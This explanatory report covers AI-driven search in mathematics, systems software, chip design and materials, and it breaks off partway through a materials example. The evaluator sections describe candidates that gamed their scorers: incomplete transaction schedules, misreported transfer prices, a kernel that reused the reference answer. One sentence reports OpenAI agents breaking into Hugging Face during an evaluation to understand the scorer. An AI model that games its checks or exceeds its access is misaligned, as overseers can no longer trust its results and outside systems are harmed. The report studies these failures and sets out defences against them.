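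Running work in parallel is a better way to save time, if the work can be divided. An evaluation that takes 100 compute-hours might finish in an hour on 100 machines. Independent sampling has no chain of steps, so the samples can all run at once. Gideoni and colleagues found that their simple methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve. The total number of steps also matters less if most are dead ends, because only the steps that lead to the final result have to run in order. AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication programs came from a line of 15 mutations. With one-hour evaluations, a lucky search could in principle follow a line of that length in 15 hours.

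This limit is much tighter when each evaluation is a laboratory experiment or a long simulation than when it is a proof check that takes seconds. Even with a fast evaluator, the model's reasoning takes time.

### What $220,000 bought on the Erdős problems

Most announcements of AI solutions to open problems leave out the failed attempts and the cost. *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (The Decoder, January 2026) described a database that put the success rate of AI attempts on Erdős problems at 1 to 2 per cent, with most successes on the easier problems.

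Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later ran a more controlled test on harder problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without internet access or human help. It had one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

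GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. Counting each failure at the $300 limit and adding the actual cost of the two successes gives a total of roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. The failed Astra attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each, because the software calculated their spending at an older model's prices. The researchers corrected for this by not counting a third solution, which had cost $405, above the limit.

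They then made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, including the original run, the model solved five problems. The total cost was over $220,000, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The table lists every success that Adamczewski and Bloom report.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
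|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Spending eleven times as much therefore produced two and a half times as many solutions, and the average cost of a solution rose from about $10,000 to about $44,000. The 14 successful attempts cost only about $4,600 in total. About 98 per cent of the money went on failed attempts, which nobody could have identified beforehand. These figures come from one loosely organised set of experiments with varying budgets and settings, so they do not give a general rate of return.

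More spending clearly helped on three of the problems. Every solution to Problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than the original $300 limit, and Problems 548 and 571 were each solved in only one of three attempts. For Problem 74, parallel attempts would mainly have saved time. Its six solutions took about 11 hours on average, but starting all six at once would have produced an answer in five hours.

The repeated solutions also give some evidence on whether attempts are independent, since the model sometimes found different arguments and sometimes repeated one. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs of Problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of Problem 126 also used three. The two disproofs of Problem 1 were essentially the same.

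Another 56 conjectures remained unsolved after two to five attempts each, 172 in total. That is too few attempts per conjecture to show that any particular one was out of reach. If an attempt had a 20 per cent chance of success, three attempts would all fail about half the time. But if all 56 had the same chance per attempt, 172 failures would make a chance above about 1.7 per cent unlikely. Attempts here cost about $1,000 on average. At that price and a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts on one chosen problem would cost $100,000 and give a 63 per cent chance of solving it.

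### A better model or a bigger budget?

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), whereas GPT-6 Astra had solved five in all of Epoch's attempts. Many of the solutions came from the collection of manuscripts that OpenAI had published earlier that month. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that one unreleased model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and used an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution.

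That figure is hard to compare with Epoch's costs because it doesn't include the number of machines that ran for those three hours, and it may leave out failed attempts. Epoch also required every solution to be in Lean, which can take far more work than the argument itself. The formal version of one earlier AI result, on the Erdős unit distance problem, needed 1.2 million lines of code for an 18-page proof. Still, if the report is roughly right, switching models achieved more on these problems than repeated attempts with GPT-6 Astra had.

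In other cases, an existing model could have solved the problem, but nobody had asked it to. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that after OpenAI announced ten results from GPT-6 Astra in August, people found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable could prove one of them in an ordinary chat. Those users already knew which problem was worth trying. Without that knowledge, a few attempts on each of many problems may produce more solutions than a large budget for one. Adamczewski and Bloom have called for a systematic study of how many more problems a model solves with a larger budget or more tries.

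## What happens when search exploits errors in the evaluator?

A search keeps whatever scores best, so it keeps bad candidates that the evaluator overrates along with the good ones. How much harm this does depends on whether the evaluator returns a pass/fail verdict or a score, and on how large its errors can get.

### Wrong answers that pass

Suppose that a share p of candidates is right, and that the evaluator passes every right candidate but also passes a wrong one with probability f. The share of passing candidates that are right is then

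p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If one candidate in 1,000 is right and the evaluator passes 1 per cent of wrong candidates, only 9 per cent of those that pass are right. Out of 100,000 candidates, all 100 right ones pass, along with 999 wrong ones. Ten million candidates would produce a hundred times as many of each, so the share would still be 9 per cent. More sampling makes it more likely that the candidates include a right answer, but does not help the user tell it from the wrong ones that pass.

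The share rises only if the generator or the evaluator improves. For it to reach 90 per cent in this example, f would have to fall to about 1 in 9,000, or p would have to rise to about 8 per cent. Adding a second test that also passes 1 per cent of wrong candidates would raise the share to 91 per cent if its errors were independent of the first test's, but would not raise it at all if the same wrong candidates passed both tests.

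*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes this limit for language models and measures it on two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check its outputs. Extended versions of both collections add many more tests. The researchers sampled at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval, and 50 on MBPP. They accepted the programs that passed the original tests, then used the extra tests to count how many of those were wrong.

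Programs that passed were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some weaker models, the programs that passed were right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, so no amount of resampling would let those models catch up. The wrong programs that passed were also worse written, breaking the prompt's naming and layout rules more often.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each right answer a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty of 0 to 8 for each wrong one. When the penalty was above zero, the best number of tries was often below ten, even if computing was free. With a weak model and a high penalty, the best number was zero.

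The formula shows why later tries can do harm. If half of a model's candidates for an easy task are right and f is 1 per cent, 99 per cent of the passing candidates are right, and the search usually finds a passing candidate within two tries. On a hard task where one candidate in 1,000 is right, the search needs about 90 tries to find a passing candidate, and 91 per cent of passing candidates are wrong. Later tries therefore go mostly to tasks where a passing answer is unreliable.

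These experiments used short tasks and models that are now old, and much of the effect came from tasks with especially poor tests, but the formula applies to any model. It also explains why proof checkers suit large searches so well. Lean brings f close to zero, although it can still accept a useless proof if the theorem is badly formalised.

### Noisy scores and the winner's curse

Scores bring a related problem. Suppose that each candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed. If the winner scores x above the average candidate, its true lead will on average be

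x · q² / (q² + e²),

where q and e are the standard deviations of quality and error. If the two are equal, half of the winner's apparent lead is error. If e is a third of q, a tenth of it is.

Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called the same effect the "optimizer's curse" when it occurs in choices between uncertain options.

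With normally distributed errors, more search still improves the winner's true quality, but by less than it raises the winner's score. If true quality and the evaluator's error have the same standard deviation, q, the best-scoring of a million candidates will score about 6.9q above the average but be only about 3.4q better than average. A perfect evaluator would need only about 2,000 candidates, 500 times fewer, to find one equally good.

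Measuring the winner again gives a fair estimate of its quality, because the error in the new measurement didn't affect which candidate won. Oved and colleagues did this in their study of width and depth because each evaluation of a transaction schedule used only one random workload. They re-evaluated the best program from every run before comparing systems. Measuring again doesn't correct for a flaw in the evaluator's code, because the flaw produces the same wrong score every time.

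Such flaws can also make extra search harmful. Suppose that valid scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that one candidate in 10,000 is a useless program that triggers a bug and scores 10. A search of 100 candidates has a 1 per cent chance of selecting such a program. The chance rises to 63 per cent with 10,000 candidates and to almost 100 per cent with 100,000. The smallest search would therefore probably return a decent program, while the largest would almost certainly return a useless one with a higher score.

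### A schedule with three transactions

Something very close to this happened on the transaction-scheduling task. A database has to process many transactions, some of which must wait for others, and a good order finishes the whole workload sooner. The evaluator used three workloads of 100 transactions each. It calculated the makespan, which is the time until the last transaction finishes, and gave a score of

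1,000,000 / (1 + makespan).

Before scoring each schedule, the evaluator checked that it was valid. But it checked only that no transaction was repeated, not that all 100 were included, so a schedule with a single transaction passed.

The best program from AdaEvolve, one of the three evolutionary systems in the study, scheduled one transaction from each workload and left out the other 297. Its makespan was 46 and its score was 21,277, about five times the best score from independent sampling. OpenEvolve's best program left out only about 45 transactions, all from one workload, and scored 4,973. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 transactions and scored 4,386.

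Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with the three-transaction program. At that rate, a single run would have a 5 per cent chance of producing it, and three runs would have about a 15 per cent chance. The exploit also raised AdaEvolve's average score to 4,766, the highest of the three systems. If both exploiting runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

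Selection then spread the exploit within a run. Once one program had dropped most of its transactions, the model kept receiving it as an example to build on. In the worst run, the 69 highest-ranked distinct programs all used the exploit, and more than a third of all candidates received the exploit's score. Independent sampling would have produced the exploit only as often as the model wrote it from scratch.

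In their later comparison by tokens, Oved and colleagues reran the best programs and counted only those that placed every transaction. AdaEvolve's advantage over independent sampling fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02, and OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its best programs had placed every transaction. So few runs exploited the evaluator in total that EvoX may have had none by luck.

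The same audit covered the other four tasks. The table shows what each evaluator accepted and how often a run's best program was an exploit.

| Task | Program the evaluator accepted | Runs with this as their best program | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Placed 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 | AdaEvolve's ratio to sampling fell from 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast | Sent none of the data | 2 of 113 | Less than 0.1 per cent |
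| Cloudcast | Misreported the price of its transfers | 2 of 113 | EvoX's ratio fell from 1.08 to 1.05 |
| PRISM | Answered 2 per cent of requests | 22 of 120 | None, because an existing check excluded it |
| Circle packing | None found | 0 of 120 | None |
| Heilbronn | None found | 0 of 120 | None |

The mathematical tasks had no exploits because their evaluators inspected the finished object. The Heilbronn evaluator, for example, rejected any answer with a point outside the triangle. The engineering evaluators relied more on information the program supplied about its own work. On Cloudcast, the simulator took prices from the program's submitted data instead of from the real network, so a program could deliver everything and pay a fraction of the true cost.

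How often exploits appear also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-5 mini, the researchers found no transaction-scheduling exploit among 118 winning programs, but three Cloudcast winners misreported their prices. An evaluator that looks sound with one model may therefore fail with another.

### Loopholes in mathematical evaluators

Mathematical evaluators are not always this safe. Many replace a continuous object with a finite approximation, which leaves gaps. For instance, an evaluator that tests whether a function is never negative by checking 1,000 points would pass a function that dips below zero only between those points. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" of this kind in their study of 67 problems. The irregular functions that exploited numerical integration in their first experiment, mentioned earlier, received mathematically impossible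 scores.

Another case tested AlphaEvolve on a problem that mathematicians had already solved: finding the smallest share of all possible triangles that a large graph can contain, given its share of all possible edges. Each program supplied 100 graphs, which the evaluator plotted as points with the share of edges on one axis and the share of triangles on the other. It joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, where a smaller area was better. The search reached an area smaller than the proven minimum.

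The evaluator's mistake was to connect the points with straight lines. A graph with half of all possible edges need not contain any triangles, while a graph with two-thirds of them must have at least 22.2 per cent of all possible triangles. Halfway along the line between these two points, the share of triangles is 11.1 per cent, but the true minimum there is 11.9 per cent. A program could therefore lower its score by choosing points whose connecting lines ran below the true curve, through combinations of edges and triangles that no graph can have. The prompt did not tell the model what problem it was working on and asked only for 100 lists of numbers.

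The researchers replaced the straight lines with a bound they could prove. Removing edges never creates triangles, and adding edges raises the share of triangles by at most three times the rise in the share of edges. With this bound, the score could not fall below the true minimum, and the search converged on the correct curve. They had noticed the error because they knew the answer, and on an open problem they could have mistaken the same impossible score for a record.

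An evaluator can also mislead even when it scores the cases it tests accurately. One example is the problem of how few distinct sums and products a set of N numbers can have, in arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. The problem is about very large N, which no computer can test directly. In the best known construction, the larger of the two counts is roughly N^(3/2). AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better with primes near one billion, but Georgiev and colleagues concluded from their analysis that the advantage came from the sets' modest size and would not last as they grew.

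In other experiments the team closed loopholes in advance. One search was for a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. A program could fake this by placing several vertices almost on top of one another, so the evaluator divided each vertex's error by the square of the shortest side. In a search for infinitely long cylinders that all touch each other, a program could have exploited rounding errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel, so the evaluator required every contact to lie inside a cube of side 100.

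### Sakana AI's fast kernels

The best-known public failure of this kind came from the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. The system used language models and evolutionary search to write faster kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations on Nvidia's graphics chips. The evaluator compared each kernel's output with a reference program's and then measured the kernel's speed. Sakana AI claimed that its kernels were often 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code.

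Outside programmers began testing the published kernels within days. One found that a kernel with a huge reported gain ran about three times slower than the ordinary code. It had passed the correctness check without doing the calculation, apparently by reusing memory that still held the reference program's answer. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, along with other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company then strengthened the evaluator and began revising its paper.

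This exploit was possible because the candidate ran in the same memory as the program that evaluated it. Agents that can run commands and use networks have many more ways to reach an evaluator. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

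### What the defences cost

Few researchers have measured how well defences against exploits work. The best figures are for **coverage checks**, which test whether a candidate has done the whole task. Oved and colleagues measured the benefit of these checks, such as the fall from 5.06 to 1.02, and the extra computation they required. They went through each run in order and re-executed a program only if its score would beat the best one already verified, which took about six re-executions per run instead of 200. They note that even these would have been unnecessary if the evaluator had recorded every candidate's coverage during the search.

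**Checking only the record-setters** should stay cheap in much larger searches. If n candidates arrive in random order, the expected number that beat all earlier ones is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

The expected number of record scores is 5.9 for 200 candidates, close to the observed six, and only 14.4 for a million. Suppose a careful check takes 100 times as much computing time as a quick one. Checking all 200 candidates quickly and six of them carefully then takes as much time as 800 quick checks, whereas checking all 200 carefully takes as much as 20,000. The saving is smaller if exploits are common, because each exploit that appears to set a record needs a careful check before the software can reject it.

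The careful check also has to avoid repeating the quick one's errors. Running the Cloudcast simulator again reproduced the false prices, and the researchers caught the exploit only by comparing the submitted data with the real network. For a problem about overlapping triangles, Georgiev and colleagues calculated the total area with geometry software, then checked it with a second evaluator that tested a dense set of points.

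**Exact arithmetic** removes rounding errors but slows the search. For one inequality, the same team tried both a fast evaluator they call "leaky", which used rounded numbers, and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. They do not say how many false scores the slower one prevented. Another option is to allow only candidates that a program can check exactly. In a problem about points and lines, the team required whole-number coordinates for the points and fractions for the slopes of the lines. The search could then no longer find certain arrangements, because they do not fit on such a grid.

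**Hidden tests** work well for measuring errors, as in the experiments by Stroebl and colleagues. The evaluator in those experiments was a smaller set of tests written by people, and the researchers leave open how the results would change if a language model wrote that set. Hidden tests also become less useful the more they are used. If a developer runs 1,000 finalists through them and keeps the ones that pass, the tests become part of the evaluator, and the formula for wrong answers applies to them too.

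**Reading the top candidates** needs no special software, and a person who opened the three-transaction program would probably have seen the exploit quickly. But finding an exploit does not recover the computing power the search used on it. Oved and colleagues had to discard three runs because exploits had filled the entire top of the ranking.

People also tend to look hardest at results that seem too good, such as a score five times the previous best. OpenEvolve's program, which left out about 45 transactions, scored only 13 per cent more than EvoX's complete schedule, a margin that looks like ordinary progress.

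## What has automated search achieved in software and chip design?

A computer can run a program, time it and test its output without human judgement, so computing systems suit automated search well. Small gains are also worth having, because a large company may run the same routine constantly for years.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, add two practical reasons. The code that needs changing is often short, such as the rule a scheduler uses to pick the next job. For many of these problems, researchers have already built simulators that need little computing power. More than a third of the papers at leading systems, networking and database conferences mainly contribute an algorithm that improves performance, so the method could apply to much of the field.

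### Speed and correctness

An evaluator can measure speed directly, but it can usually test correctness only in part. If a faster version of a program gives a wrong answer on one input in a million, a thousand random tests will miss the error 99.9 per cent of the time. Search makes such errors more likely, because a program often runs faster when it skips a step that is rarely needed.

The safest approach is to let the search change only decisions that cannot affect the answer. For example, a load balancer chooses which copy of a service handles each query, and a bad choice makes the reply slower but not wrong. When the search has to change the calculation itself, people can test candidates during the search and then examine the winner more thoroughly. Google has used both approaches with AlphaEvolve.

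### AlphaEvolve's work at Google

Novikov and colleagues report four uses of AlphaEvolve in Google's computing. All the figures come from Google, and outsiders cannot check them without access to its machines and code.

| Use | Baseline | Reported gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling | Rule already in production | 0.7% of all computing resources recovered | Simulation, then measurements after rollout |
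| Matrix-multiplication kernel | Rule designed by experts | 23% faster on average; Gemini training time cut by 1% | Timing on real chips |
| Attention code for GPUs | Code already optimised by a compiler | 32% faster; 15% for the surrounding steps | Timing, random tests and expert review |
| Circuit in a TPU, Google's AI chip | Highly optimised design | Unnecessary bits removed; no figure given | Checks by chip designers |

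The scheduling rule decides which machine should run a new job. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take more jobs even if half its processors are idle, and those processors are then "stranded". AlphaEvolve's rule gives each machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job needs and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other goals. Suppose that a job needs 4 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 16 GB free scores −3. One with 5 processors and 80 GB free scores about −9, because c/m is 8. Choosing the second machine would leave it with 72 GB of memory but only one processor, which few jobs could use. The rule ranks only machines that can already run the job, so it cannot cause an invalid assignment. Google preferred it to a neural network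 partly because engineers can read and debug it.

AlphaEvolve also sped up the matrix multiplication kernels used to train Gemini, without changing what they calculate, by improving the rule for dividing a large multiplication into smaller pieces. Making the kernels 23 per cent faster cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, which suggests that they had taken up roughly 5 per cent of it. Novikov and colleagues say the search took days, whereas earlier tuning had taken months of engineering.

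The attention code needed more checking because AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated instructions. The evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

The circuit is the weakest of the four results. Other design tools later in the process found the same simplification independently, so the finished chip would probably have included it anyway.

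### The May 2026 review

A year later, Novikov and colleagues published a list of further uses. AlphaEvolve had improved how Spanner, Google's large database, reorganises stored data. This reduced "write amplification", the ratio of the data a system physically writes to the data it was asked to write, by 20 per cent. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for choosing what to remove from a cache in two days, where similar work had previously taken people months. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit that had gone into the next TPU. He gave no measurements, and it is unclear whether this is the circuit from the year before.

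AlphaEvolve also improved a neural network that Google had trained to propose settings for power stations on an electricity grid. The aim is to meet demand at low cost without breaking physical limits. AlphaEvolve raised the share of cases in which the network found a feasible solution from 14 per cent to over 88 per cent, where "feasible" means that the solution breaks no limits, not that it is the cheapest. The baseline was Google's own network, not the software that grid operators use. Kohli and Vahdat make clear in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems* that the benefit for grids comes from simulations.

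Google's customers have also used AlphaEvolve. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the freight company FM Logistic improved its routing by 10.4 per cent, saving over 15,000 km a year. If the percentage refers to distance, the routes total only about 145,000 km a year. The review reports only successes, so it shows that AlphaEvolve is useful in many settings but not how often it works.

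### Systems research outside Google

Cheng, Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley provide evidence from outside Google, although the company helped fund their research. They used OpenEvolve, the open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, on 11 problems. The evolved program beat its baseline on nine, matched it on one and did worse on one. Each search took at most 12 hours and cost at most $20, not counting the hours or days researchers spent setting it up.

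One of the best results concerns large language models that are divided into "experts", parts of the network that each handle some of the input. As demand shifts, software has to redistribute the experts among GPUs to keep the load even. An open program from the Chinese company DeepSeek took 540 milliseconds to do this, a private version from a leading AI company took 19.6, and a program evolved by automated search took 3.7, with equally even loads. The private and evolved programs both work mainly by dealing out experts in a zigzag, so that each GPU gets a mix of busy and quiet ones. The private version had never been published, so the language models used in the search had probably not seen it in training.

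In another case, the search started from a random order and rediscovered the best published method for scheduling database transactions as they arrive. The researchers suspect that the models had learned this method from the original paper. When the researchers removed the limits on running time and reordering, the search found a new method that beat the published one by 34 per cent.

The size of these gains is uncertain. The paper's summary table gives a twofold speedup for the expert-balancing program instead of fivefold, and a 20 per cent gain for the transactions instead of 34. Different students ran the studies with different settings. The researchers regard their results as a lower bound on what such systems can do, but errors in the evaluators could have inflated some of them. Oved and colleagues later found exploits in versions of two of these tasks, as the previous section described.

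Most of the results also come from simulators, some of them very simple. The expert-balancing simulator has 168 lines of code, and the transaction simulator assumes that every operation takes the same time. Cheng, Liu and colleagues recommend starting with simulators that need little computing power, then moving to more detailed ones and finally to the real system, since a simple simulator's ranking of designs may change on real machines.

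### Tuning on past workloads

Engineers often test a design on realistic work by recording what happened on a real system and replaying the recording. This lets them compare thousands of designs under identical conditions, but a search can fit the recording instead of the general problem. In an extreme case, a cache program could memorise the order of requests and keep exactly the right items, which would earn a perfect score on the recording but be useless for the next day's requests.

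Cheng, Liu and colleagues used recordings to study "spot" machines, which cloud companies rent out for 60 to 90 per cent less than usual but can take back at any time. A customer with a deadline has to decide when to risk using them. The best published policy keeps the job on a steady schedule and, if it falls behind, takes any spot machine available, so it can waste time switching to machines that soon disappear. The evolved policy takes into account how stable spot machines have been recently and sometimes waits for a better one. It increased the savings by 7 per cent on average and met every deadline.

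The search used 30 per cent of the recordings, and the researchers then tested the winning policy on the full set, so most but not all of the test data was new to it. In a separate experiment, they ran the search with only one pattern of availability, and the resulting policy did worse on other patterns.

Holding back recordings does not solve every problem. New recordings from the same month may share patterns that change by the next year. Recordings also don't show how a design would change the conditions it runs in. If thousands of customers adopted the same spot policy, they would compete for the same machines, and the availability in the old recordings would no longer apply.

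The best protection is to test a design on later data and then measure it in use, as Google did with its scheduling rule. AlphaEvolve tuned the rule on past snapshots of the data centres, Google tested it on recent workloads that were not used in the tuning, and measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator. For the matrix kernel, Google ran a narrower test. It collected the matrix sizes its engineers were using, gave AlphaEvolve half of them and tested the result on the other half. This shows that the kernel works for other sizes in current use, but not that it will suit future models.

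### How good are AI-written GPU kernels?

After Sakana AI's false speedups, researchers put more work into testing kernels fairly. A common benchmark, *KernelBench* (2025), tests whether a model can replace code written in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, with a faster kernel. In the original tests, models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20 per cent of tasks on average.

By 2026 the scores looked much better, but part of the improvement came from a slow baseline. Nvidia's chips have a mode called TF32, which multiplies matrices faster by keeping fewer digits. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) compares kernels with PyTorch running in this mode and tests correctness more strictly. GPT-5.5 had an average speedup of 1.43 under the usual rules but 0.88 under the new ones. A speedup of 0.88 means a task takes about 14 per cent longer than in PyTorch. None of the seven leading models tested,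 which included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged above 1 at any level of difficulty.

Faster kernels can also use more memory. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28 per cent used more peak memory than PyTorch. Its kernels saved memory on 82 per cent of single-operation tasks, but on only 36 per cent of those with a complete neural network.

The choice of tasks matters too. Many of KernelBench's tasks come from older networks such as AlexNet and VGG, according to *FastKernels* (2026). The benchmark in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) instead takes its tasks from records of real use and weights each by its share of running time. Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 1 per cent of the time saves only 0.5 per cent of the total, while a 10 per cent speedup of one that takes 30 per cent saves 2.7 per cent. Another recent benchmark, SOL-ExecBench, compares kernels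 with the fastest speed the hardware allows, so a slow baseline cannot make them look better than they are.

These scores are compatible with Google's results, because KernelBench tests whether a model can write good kernels for many different tasks, whereas Google searched for improvements to a few routines that it uses heavily. Stronger models have also appeared since the July 2026 tests. But the fall from 1.43 to 0.88 shows that a reported speedup means little unless the baseline is code that a competent engineer would use.

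### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

Evaluation is harder in chip design, because nobody can build thousands of chips to compare them. One step is to place the "macros", large blocks that are mostly memory, before other software places the many smaller parts and connects everything with wires. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a system now called AlphaChip could do this in under six hours, and that its results matched or beat those of human experts on all key measures. AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning instead of a language model. It places macros one at a time and receives a score only at the end. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises it for needing many attempts to learn.

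The score is a proxy cost, which estimates how good the finished chip would be. In the tests described below it was

W + 0.5D + 0.5C,

where W measures the length of the wires, D how densely the parts are packed and C how congested the wiring is. Lower is better. The formula contains no direct measure of the chip's speed or power use.

Critics soon questioned the result. A 2022 study inside Google claimed that simulated annealing did better. This older method makes random changes and becomes less likely to accept bad ones as it runs. In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Diego, published its own replication, which also favoured annealing. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the San Diego team had not run AlphaChip as published. They said it had left out pre-training, in which the system practises on other chip designs, used 26 processes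 to collect experience instead of 512, stopped some training too early and tested on older kinds of chip. They also said that *Nature* had investigated the criticisms and upheld the paper.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues created AlphaChip. Igor Markov, one of its main critics, worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. A senior member of the San Diego team had helped develop RePlAce, an earlier placement program that Google claimed to have outperformed.

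#### The second replication

The San Diego team then repeated its work with most of these objections in mind. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues started from Google's pre-trained model, used 256 collecting processes, doubled the recommended training and added designs for modern 7-nanometre chips. They then completed each layout with commercial software so that they could measure the result as well as the proxy cost.

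They tested three designs, each in three manufacturing technologies. Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases, and a commercial placement tool had the shortest wiring in eight. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measures in five of six cases. The table gives the results for one large design, a four-core processor called BlackParrot, in 45-nanometre technology. The timing shortfall is the total lateness of signals across the chip, so smaller is better.

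| Method | Proxy cost | Wiring (metres) | Timing shortfall (ns) | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 | 0.3 |
| Commercial tool | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 | Not applicable |

Annealing had the best proxy cost but the worst timing, and the reverse was true of the human layout. This counts against using proxy cost as AlphaChip's target, and also against treating a better proxy cost as proof that annealing makes better chips. AlphaChip had better timing than annealing in six of the nine cases according to the paper's text, or five according to its table. Even that comparison is unreliable, because nine AlphaChip runs on one smaller design, trained from scratch, gave timing shortfalls ranging from 60 to 355 nanoseconds.

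Cheng, Kahng and colleagues also took 30 good AlphaChip layouts of one design and compared their ranking by proxy cost with their ranking on each final measure. The rank correlation was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and only 0.05 for the worst timing delay. The layout with the lower proxy cost would therefore have shorter wires in about 70 per cent of pairs, but do better on worst delay in only about 53 per cent.

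Goldie and colleagues had already responded to a similar finding from the first replication. They argued that proxies in machine learning are often only weakly related to the real goal, and that leaving out the worse layouts distorts the comparison. A proxy may be good at rejecting bad layouts, but a long search ends by choosing among good ones, and among those this proxy barely predicts timing.

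#### What the finished chips show

Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in real products. Goldie and colleagues list 10 layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the later Trillium chip and seven in Google's Axion processors. This shows that the layouts were good enough for expensive production hardware, but not that they were better than the alternatives, because Google did not manufacture the same chips with rival layouts.

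The best evidence for AlphaChip's superiority is a blind study that Google ran in May 2020. Engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks by their final measures without knowing which method had produced them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. It also came first more often than the human experts. The blocks were Google's own designs, which may suit AlphaChip better than the public designs used in the replications. Commercial tools have also changed since 2020. Outsiders cannot repeat the study because Google has not released the TPU designs. According to Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, neither the data nor the code behind the *Nature* paper was fully available as of November 2025.

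## Do materials selected by simulation exist and work?

A computer can propose crystals far faster than chemists can make them, so a large search for new materials has to score candidates by simulation. The usual score estimates whether a crystal would be stable. Only laboratory experiments can show whether the crystal forms and whether it is useful.

### How a simulation scores a crystal

A crystal is a small block of atoms that repeats in every direction. Density functional theory (DFT) uses quantum mechanics to estimate its energy. Tracking how every electron interacts with all the others would take far too much computing, so DFT works with the density of electrons at each point in space. The software finds the density with the lowest energy, moves the atoms slightly in the direction of the forces on them, and repeats both steps until the forces almost vanish. The theory is exact in principle,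 but nobody knows the exact form of one term in the energy, so every calculation approximates that term.

The result is an energy per atom, usually given in millielectronvolts (meV). Subtracting the energy of the pure elements gives the formation energy, and a negative value means the elements release energy when they combine. But a crystal with a negative formation energy can still break up into other compounds. It counts as stable only if no mixture of known crystals with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The lowest energies at each composition form a surface called the convex hull. Stable crystals lie on the hull, and the height of any other crystal above it is the energy it would release by breaking up.

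Even DFT is too slow for a billion candidates, so researchers train neural networks on earlier DFT results, use them to discard most candidates, and run DFT on the rest. The networks approximate DFT results, which in turn approximate the properties of the real crystal.

### How an error of 25 meV changes the verdict

Suppose that elements A and B form two known compounds, A₃B with a formation energy of −300 meV per atom and AB₃ with −340. A mixture with equal numbers of atoms from each contains as much A as B, and its energy is

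(−300 − 340) / 2 = −320 meV per atom.

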